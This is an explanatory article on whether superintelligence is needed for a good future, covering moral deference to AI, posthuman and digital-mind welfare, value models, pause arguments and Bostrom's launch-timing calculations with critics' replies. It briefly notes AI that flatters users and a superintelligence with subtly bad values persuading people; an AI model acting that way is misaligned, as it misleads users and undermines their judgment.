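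The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in these studies. In February, MacAskill told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that ChatGPT had helped enormously with the mathematics of a new theory in population ethics. But formal philosophy of this kind is close to mathematics, where AI is strongest. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

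### Should people accept moral conclusions they can't follow?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposes a principle of epistemic deference: people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion wherever feasible, because it is more likely to be true than their own. Mathematicians can trust the computer-checked proof of the four color theorem without following every step, but ethics has no comparable proof checker. A superintelligence with subtly bad values might sound just as convincing as a wise one.

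Yudkowsky suggests deferring more readily to a warning than to a command. If our incomprehensibly advanced future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. A society can usually resume a practice it stopped by mistake, but it may never be able to undo a complete redesign of itself. However, stopping a practice such as medical research can also harm people.

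If people stop doing wrong only because an AI told them to, that is still moral progress for the victims. When an interviewer suggested that enslaved people would hardly have cared what motivated the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, Brown agreed. Chickens wouldn't care why factory farms had closed either. But people who don't know why something is wrong may start doing it again when it becomes profitable, and they won't recognize the same wrong in a new form.

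An AI's moral explanations might not help much at first. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters. The priest would need to learn many other ideas first. Humanity could stop a suspect practice on an AI's advice and spend the next century trying to understand the reasons. If people still couldn't understand them by then, they would have to decide whether the AI was wiser than they were or wrong.

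AI systems could earn some trust by making sealed predictions. Researchers could ask a system which moral conclusions a group would reach after a year of discussion without AI, then compare the prediction with the result. A good record would be evidence that the system could do part of what extrapolated volition requires, but it would not show that the group's conclusions were right.

Relying on AI could also weaken people's own judgment. A 2025 study found that after Polish clinics introduced AI assistance for some colonoscopies, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors detected precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and moral judgment may not decline the way a visual skill does. But a society that lost the habit of moral argument would be less able to notice that its AI had gone wrong.

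MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, and he told Wiblin that a handful of companies currently determine how AI systems use that discretion. He would like the systems to help people reflect and consider others, without promoting one particular moral view. Wiblin replied that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against a goal of making them better people. An AI that argued with its users could sharpen their judgment, but Cheng's participants preferred AI that flattered them, and companies competing for customers have good reason to supply it.

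## Are some goods possible only with superhuman minds?

Suppose humanity ended aging, settled other stars, made itself safe and corrected its worst moral mistakes, all with human minds and limited AI. It might still lack some of the best goods because no human mind can have them. Superhuman minds would then be necessary in the constitutive sense, as part of those goods.

### Lives beyond the human range

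In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. He considers the capacities to stay healthy, think (which includes appreciating music and humor) and feel. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, though others might be wretched, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive today.

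A child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Bostrom suggests that adults may be in the same position with emotions that human brains can't produce. He also imagines a tribe that has never left a narrow valley. If somebody climbed the ridge and saw plains, forests and a sea, the tribe could reasonably expect to find valuable things there, even though nobody had explored it yet. Posthumans could likewise have far more kinds of thoughts and feelings than people can, and it would be a strange coincidence if all the best ones were among those that humans can have.

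This is a good reason to think the best posthuman life is better than the best human life, but it doesn't show how much better. Bostrom also points out that people who already have a lot of some ability, such as musical talent, seem especially eager for more, so the benefits may continue beyond the human maximum. He admits that this is anecdotal.

Bostrom's evidence about health is better. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 percent would not have given up any remaining time for excellent health. But a healthy 200-year-old of ordinary intelligence would be posthuman by his definition, so this part of his case doesn't require superhuman minds. The parts about thinking and feeling do, but sufficiently enhanced humans or brain emulations could have such minds without anyone building superintelligent AI.

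### What superintelligence might take away

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. Machines can then do everything better than people, so human effort no longer has any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) gives some of its examples. Exercise would be unnecessary if tiny machines could condition people's bodies while they slept, and so would studying if AI could edit knowledge into their brains.

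Bostrom thinks such lives could still be wonderful. People could feel intense pleasure and experience great beauty, and AI could design challenges that used their enhanced abilities. The Independent mentions his example of climbing Mount Everest, which nobody needs to do but many people find meaningful. Someone might also value a gift because a friend made it by hand, even if a machine could make a much better one.

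Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how to weigh these pleasures against a loss of meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could hardly do if machines had made their efforts redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough.

If Metz is right, some goods may be possible only *without* superintelligence. Curing a disease that nobody else could cure matters in a way that winning a game does not. Enhanced humans could still achieve things of this kind, because they would make the discoveries themselves, but people who chose not to enhance themselves might lose the chance.

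### Welfare doesn't require genius

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could get far more well-being from the same resources than humans can. They call such minds super-beneficiaries, and say that many moral views would count failing to create them as an existential catastrophe.

One argument is that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Designers of digital minds could remove this imbalance, and perhaps create pleasures that no human brain could have. The same skills could also produce extreme suffering.

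Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could outdo humans, which the table combines into six. They note that enhanced or emulated people could also have at least some of these advantages.

| Source of extra welfare | Does it need superhuman intelligence? | Could enhanced humans or emulations have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast copying and low living costs | No | Emulations could |
| Faster thought | Only because a fast enough mind counts as a speed superintelligence | Emulations could |
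| More pleasure and less pain | Apparently not | Yes, though large changes might threaten personal identity |
| Preferences that are stronger or easier to satisfy | No | Perhaps, if they could change what they want |
| Greater knowledge and achievement | Probably, for the greatest examples | Yes, with enough enhancement |
| A larger or smaller mind | Unknown | Emulations might |

Most of these advantages have little to do with intelligence. A digital mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would have everything it wanted without needing to be intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that much of the human brain processes detailed images, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as everyone else. If minds' welfare grows more slowly than the resources they need as they get bigger, the best use of resources might even be to create vast numbers of minds much simpler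 than ours.

Intelligence might also come without welfare. A program can play chess better than any human without enjoying it. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, but if they are wrong, a superintelligence might have no experiences for its abilities to improve.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that that paper confuses minds that each benefit more with minds that are more numerous. A billion contented emulations of ordinary people could have enormous total welfare without any of them having a superhuman mind. Someone who cares about total welfare could therefore get much of what they want without superhuman minds, unlike someone who thinks the best experiences are irreplaceable.

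People might still need a superintelligence to design happy digital minds, but only as a means. As with any other design problem, human researchers with weaker AI might be able to do the work more slowly.

### Would enhanced people still want what we want?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises people's abilities to around the best human level, but rejects radical enhancement far beyond it. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) reports that Agar's benchmarks include Einstein's intellect and the 122-year life of Jeanne Calment. Agar thinks that if people fully understood radical enhancement, they would prefer to stay much as they are. In his view, some experiences are valuable to us because we are human, and a radically enhanced person might stop caring about them, or about the people who shared them.

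Agar doubts that enhanced people's approval of their own enhancement should count for much. A review of his 2014 book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, describes his comparison with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but adopt the aliens' values completely. Their satisfaction afterward gives no one else a reason to want to be taken over. This is a problem for Bostrom, who relies partly on the judgment of people who already have an ability.

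Bostrom replies that growing up also changes people in ways they can't foresee, yet nobody thinks children should stay children. He thinks people could remain themselves if they changed gradually and by choice, and kept their memories, relationships and old abilities. But nobody can yet vouch from experience for becoming posthuman, as adults can for growing up.

Blackford suggests that human values already include some openness to changing ourselves. If so, staying exactly as we are could also go against what we value. He sees some reason to proceed in small steps, which would at least give people a chance to stop if they began losing things they cared about.

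In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar says his argument about identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. He also accepts that it can be reasonable to risk death to avoid a greater risk of death, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff. By the same reasoning, a few people might reasonably accept radical enhancement if humanity would otherwise probably destroy itself.

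The argument also doesn't apply to new digital minds, which would have no human identity to lose. Someone who accepts the argument but still wants posthuman goods to exist might therefore prefer creating new minds to enhancing people. Agar also opposes creating such minds, because beings with much greater needs or moral status could have a stronger claim to resources than humans do.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest. Someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Humans could still be vastly richer than today, because the economy would be so much larger. The agreement would be hard to keep for millions of years after humans had become a tiny minority.

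### One low score can ruin the total

How much humanity would lose by leaving out superhuman minds depends partly on how the factors that make a future valuable combine. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of several factors. In their example, the factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, so one low score removes nearly all the value. If five independent factors each took a random value between 0 and 1, only about one future in 1,300 would achieve more than half of the possible value.

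A simple version of the model is

expected value = survival × reach × efficiency × quality

Survival is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Reach is the share of available resources that civilization uses. Efficiency is how many years of life it gets from those resources, and quality is how good each year is, both compared with the best possible. The scores in this table are invented.

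| Future | Survival | Reach | Efficiency | Quality | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Emulations of ordinary people | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Superhuman minds created by superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 32% |

With an efficiency of 0.01, biological humans could achieve at most 1 percent of the possible value, even if everything else were perfect. Making minds digital brings a bigger improvement than making them smarter. If emulated people could raise their quality of life to 0.9 by enhancing themselves, without making survival less likely, the expected value would be 52 percent.

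Whether superintelligence is a better choice than ordinary emulations depends heavily on how good superhuman experiences could be. With these scores, superintelligence is better if its chance of survival is above 44 percent. If an ordinary life scored 0.05 for quality instead of 0.5, a 5 percent chance would be enough.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to think the best experiences could be far better than ordinary ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he meant it literally. Such reports are evidence that human experiences vary greatly, but we can't learn from them how good nonhuman experiences could be.

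The model also treats civilization as uniform. If a tenth of resources went to digital minds with an efficiency of 1 and the rest went to biological humans, the average efficiency would be about 0.11, eleven times as high as with humans alone. A civilization could therefore gain a lot even if most people didn't change.

### What if value has an upper bound?

All these figures assume that twice as many equally good lives are always twice as valuable. Perhaps value instead levels off once there is enough of it. Let x be reach × efficiency × quality, and let

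value = (1 + k) × x/(x + k)

where k is the amount of good at which value reaches about half its maximum. Multiplying by the chance of survival then gives the expected value.

| Future | No bound | k = 0.1 | k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 0.4% | 4% | 66% |
| Emulations of ordinary people | 29% | 69% | 80% |
| Superhuman minds created by superintelligence | 32% | 48% | 50% |

In this example, ordinary emulations do better than superintelligence even with a fairly high bound. With the lower bound, biological humans also do better than superintelligence, because extra good adds little value and survival matters most.

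Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that bounded value would usually make a good future this easy to achieve. If the bound applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilizations, humanity's contribution is probably too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the limit. Doubling that contribution would then still nearly double its value.

The bound might instead apply only to what humanity adds, with good and bad things counted separately. In that case, a civilization that filled 10^22 star systems could lose more than half the possible value if one part in 10^22 of its resources produced suffering. But this seems a reason to stay small rather than to create superhuman minds. A happy civilization around one star could already have much of the possible value and would have far fewer places where something could go badly wrong.

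If the bound applies to the total after subtracting bad things from good ones, a large civilization could tolerate some suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this view implausible because a tiny change could matter far too much. If the good and bad things in millions of galaxies exactly canceled out, adding one happy society around a single star could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

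MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) proposes another kind of bound. It compares possible experiences to points on a color wheel. Each good experience lights up a small area, but similar experiences add less and less light to it. On this view, filling the universe with copies of one perfectly happy mind would leave most of the wheel dark.

An upper bound on value could also strengthen the case for superhuman minds. If the goods available to human minds could provide only a tenth of the maximum possible value, a civilization of ordinary humans could never exceed that share, however many galaxies it filled. Once people had realized those goods, a few minds of a new kind could add more value than billions of additional people, whether the new minds were AI systems or had once been human.

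## What is lost if the same goals are reached later?

Suppose humans could cure aging and settle other stars without superintelligence, but would take several centuries longer. Someone who cares equally about everybody who might ever live would see almost no loss in the delay itself, but people alive today could lose centuries of life.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If the settlers were simulated minds on enormous computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

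Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1 percent of even one billion years is 10 million.

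Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of humanity's potential out of reach, which gives an even longer figure of about 50 million years. By the same estimate, a 50-year pause would lose one part in 100 million. According to the EA Forum's glossary entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase today usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing it badly, rather than from doing it late.

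The bigger problem with waiting is that something might destroy civilization in the meantime. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at 1 in 10,000 per century. That risk alone would make the expected loss each year 5,000 times as large as the loss of distant galaxies. Weapons and engineered diseases make the expected loss much larger. On this view, it hardly matters how long the slower routes take, provided civilization survives the wait.

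### What the argument assumes

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, lists four assumptions behind Bostrom's reasoning:

1. Twice as many resources produce twice as much value.
2. It would not be bad if everyone alive today died painlessly and other people immediately took over their work.
3. Delay doesn't change how good the civilization that finally settles space will be.
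4. Benefits count just as much however late they arrive.

Barnett doesn't find any of the assumptions overwhelmingly compelling. Bostrom had argued that the first and fourth could be relaxed somewhat, but the fourth can't be relaxed much. If benefits count for 1 percent less with each year of delay, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth waiting only about one year. Even at a thousandth of that discount rate, it is worth waiting only about 1,000 years.

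Barnett mainly objects to the third assumption, arguing that people who fear that a small error in an AI's values could ruin the future should also worry about what a million years of cultural and biological change would do to human values. If each century of delay made the eventual civilization 1 percent worse, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of about a century. That would rule out million-year delays, but not a pause of a few decades. Human values might also improve during the wait.

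A pause on AI might never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that turned into a plan to phase it out. Barnett thinks a pause could last for decades or centuries if companies first had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that. As computing got cheaper, governments would need more and more surveillance to enforce the pause, and people might come to see a world without technological progress as natural. He doesn't consider a permanent pause very likely.

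Even a fairly small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters. Suppose superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of going well if built today and would have a 90 percent chance after a pause. If never building it would lose nearly all of humanity's potential, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. If humanity could achieve half of its potential without superintelligence, the limit rises to 25 percent, because a permanent pause would lose less.

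### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people who already exist. His simplest model assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years, and a failed one would kill everyone immediately. If x is the chance of failure, launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

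(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

This limit assumes that people would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If other medical advances raised that to L years, the limit would be 1 − L/1,400. The last column of the table assumes that superintelligence would also make each year of life twice as good.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Launching now is better if the risk is below | The same, if life also becomes twice as good |
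|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 96% |
| 400 | 71% | 86% |
| 1,400 | 0% | 50% |

Modest progress in medicine barely changes the result. Nobody knows whether medicine could extend life by centuries without superintelligence, but if there were a one-in-four chance that people now alive would get 1,400 years that way, their average would be 380 years and the limit on acceptable risk would fall to 73 percent. The limit also falls if superintelligence achieves less than Bostrom hopes. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

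### How long should they wait?

People can also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching against the other dangers that civilization faces in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the danger of waiting is that people will die before the launch, which he puts at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

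(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is how fast safety research reduces the risk.

If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people now alive do best to launch it after about 9 years, when the risk is 19 percent. A civilization that cared only about its own long-run survival, and faced a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, would wait about four times as long, until the risk from launching was just under 1 percent.

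Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time, so each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
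|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life matter | 97% | None | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

The 3 percent discount makes the biggest difference to the limit. It reduces 1,400 years of life to the equivalent of about 33, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the one people already have. Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

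All these waits are probably too short, because a death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for the near future. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the 9.4-year wait in the first row becomes about 20 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since people now alive will become more likely to die as they age.

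Older and younger people also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. If death rates follow the Gompertz law and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old gains from an immediate launch at any risk below about 33 percent, but a 50-year-old gains only if the risk is below about 3 percent. Bostrom points out that if society gave extra weight to the people who are worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, the best launch date would probably be earlier.

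He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends developing AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before putting it fully to use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away and a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If people could develop AGI immediately, the best choice under his model would be to do so and launch it 1.3 years later, with a risk of about 26 percent. Letting AGI arrive on schedule and then pausing for the same time would lower the risk to about 16 percent. His advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

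### What if a cure for aging comes first?

If people stopped aging before anyone launched superintelligence, they would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom models this by assuming that as soon as AGI is available, the death rate falls to a level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If AGI is available now and has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, this change lengthens the best pause in his model from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. If the chance is 80 percent, the best pause goes from 6.3 years to 18.

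These pauses are still fairly short, partly because most of the safety progress comes early. The 3 percent discount rate also makes people impatient even when they are unlikely to die. At 1.5 percent, the best pauses are 14.9 and 33.8 years. Someone who didn't discount the future would have much less reason to hurry.

Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall so quickly. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. AI that is nearly AGI might also raise death rates by making biological weapons easier to produce. He thinks a medical breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

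However, people could choose to wait longer for superintelligence even before an anti-aging treatment arrived. If they were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years with a lower risk of death than a 10-year wait carries today. Good evidence of progress against aging would therefore weaken the case for haste well before anyone lived to 150.

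When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that he treats this possibility as a side calculation and never estimates how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the case for accepting a high risk depends on having no other way to live much longer.

### Whose preferences count?

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to the age of 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

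On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery. He argued that the paper has a social planner calculate whether to operate, whereas a real patient gets to decide and might care about their children or about the world not ending. Bostrom replied that a patient can still use an analysis of the tradeoffs, as can whoever makes decisions about AI. He added that caring about one's children favors waiting, while caring about one's parents favors hurrying. This doesn't address concern for descendants who haven't been born yet.

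Oliver Habryka objected to leaving those descendants out. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality, and we would probably not exist. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this perspective the whole truth about ethics, and that his earlier papers had explored the opposite one. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Habryka pointed out that governments do plan very far ahead for climate change and nuclear waste.

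Haggstrom anticipates the defense that Bostrom was only exploring one perspective, but isn't satisfied by it. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the analysis of future generations for later, since policymakers might act on the first in the meantime.

Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. Another commenter reran the first version of the timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about themselves would do best to wait 8 months. The more generous people would wait 11 years, which would reduce their life expectancy from 1,120 more years to about 1,008 but cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

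The same commenter asked whether it would be right to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is equivalent to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same.

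Other commenters pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few people used superintelligence to enslave everyone else. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 percent to 49. But Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a launch less dangerous than the model assumes.

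### Preserving the brains of people who die

Much less would be lost by waiting if people who died in the meantime could be brought back to life. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend preserving their brains until medicine can revive them. Several commenters asked why Bostrom's paper doesn't mention brain preservation, since it would weaken his case for haste.

Bostrom agreed that better brain preservation would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain, and have for decades. Yet hardly anyone uses them, perhaps partly because a revived person would have missed years of other people's lives. He expects treatments for aging to be more popular.

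The possibility of reviving people who die before launch could make a much longer wait worthwhile. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Without revival, the best wait is about 9 years. If a successful superintelligence could revive half of the people who had died by then, the best wait would be about 17 years. If it could revive nine out of ten, the best wait would be about 41 years, and the risk at launch would be less than 1 percent. These figures depend on both how well preservation works and how many people choose it. If only one person in a thousand chose it, the best date for everyone else would hardly change.

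For an individual, the case for preservation is similar to Bostrom's case for superintelligence. One commenter suggested replacing the chance that AI kills everyone with the chance that preservation fails. Even a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average to someone who is about to die anyway, and preservation puts nobody else at risk.
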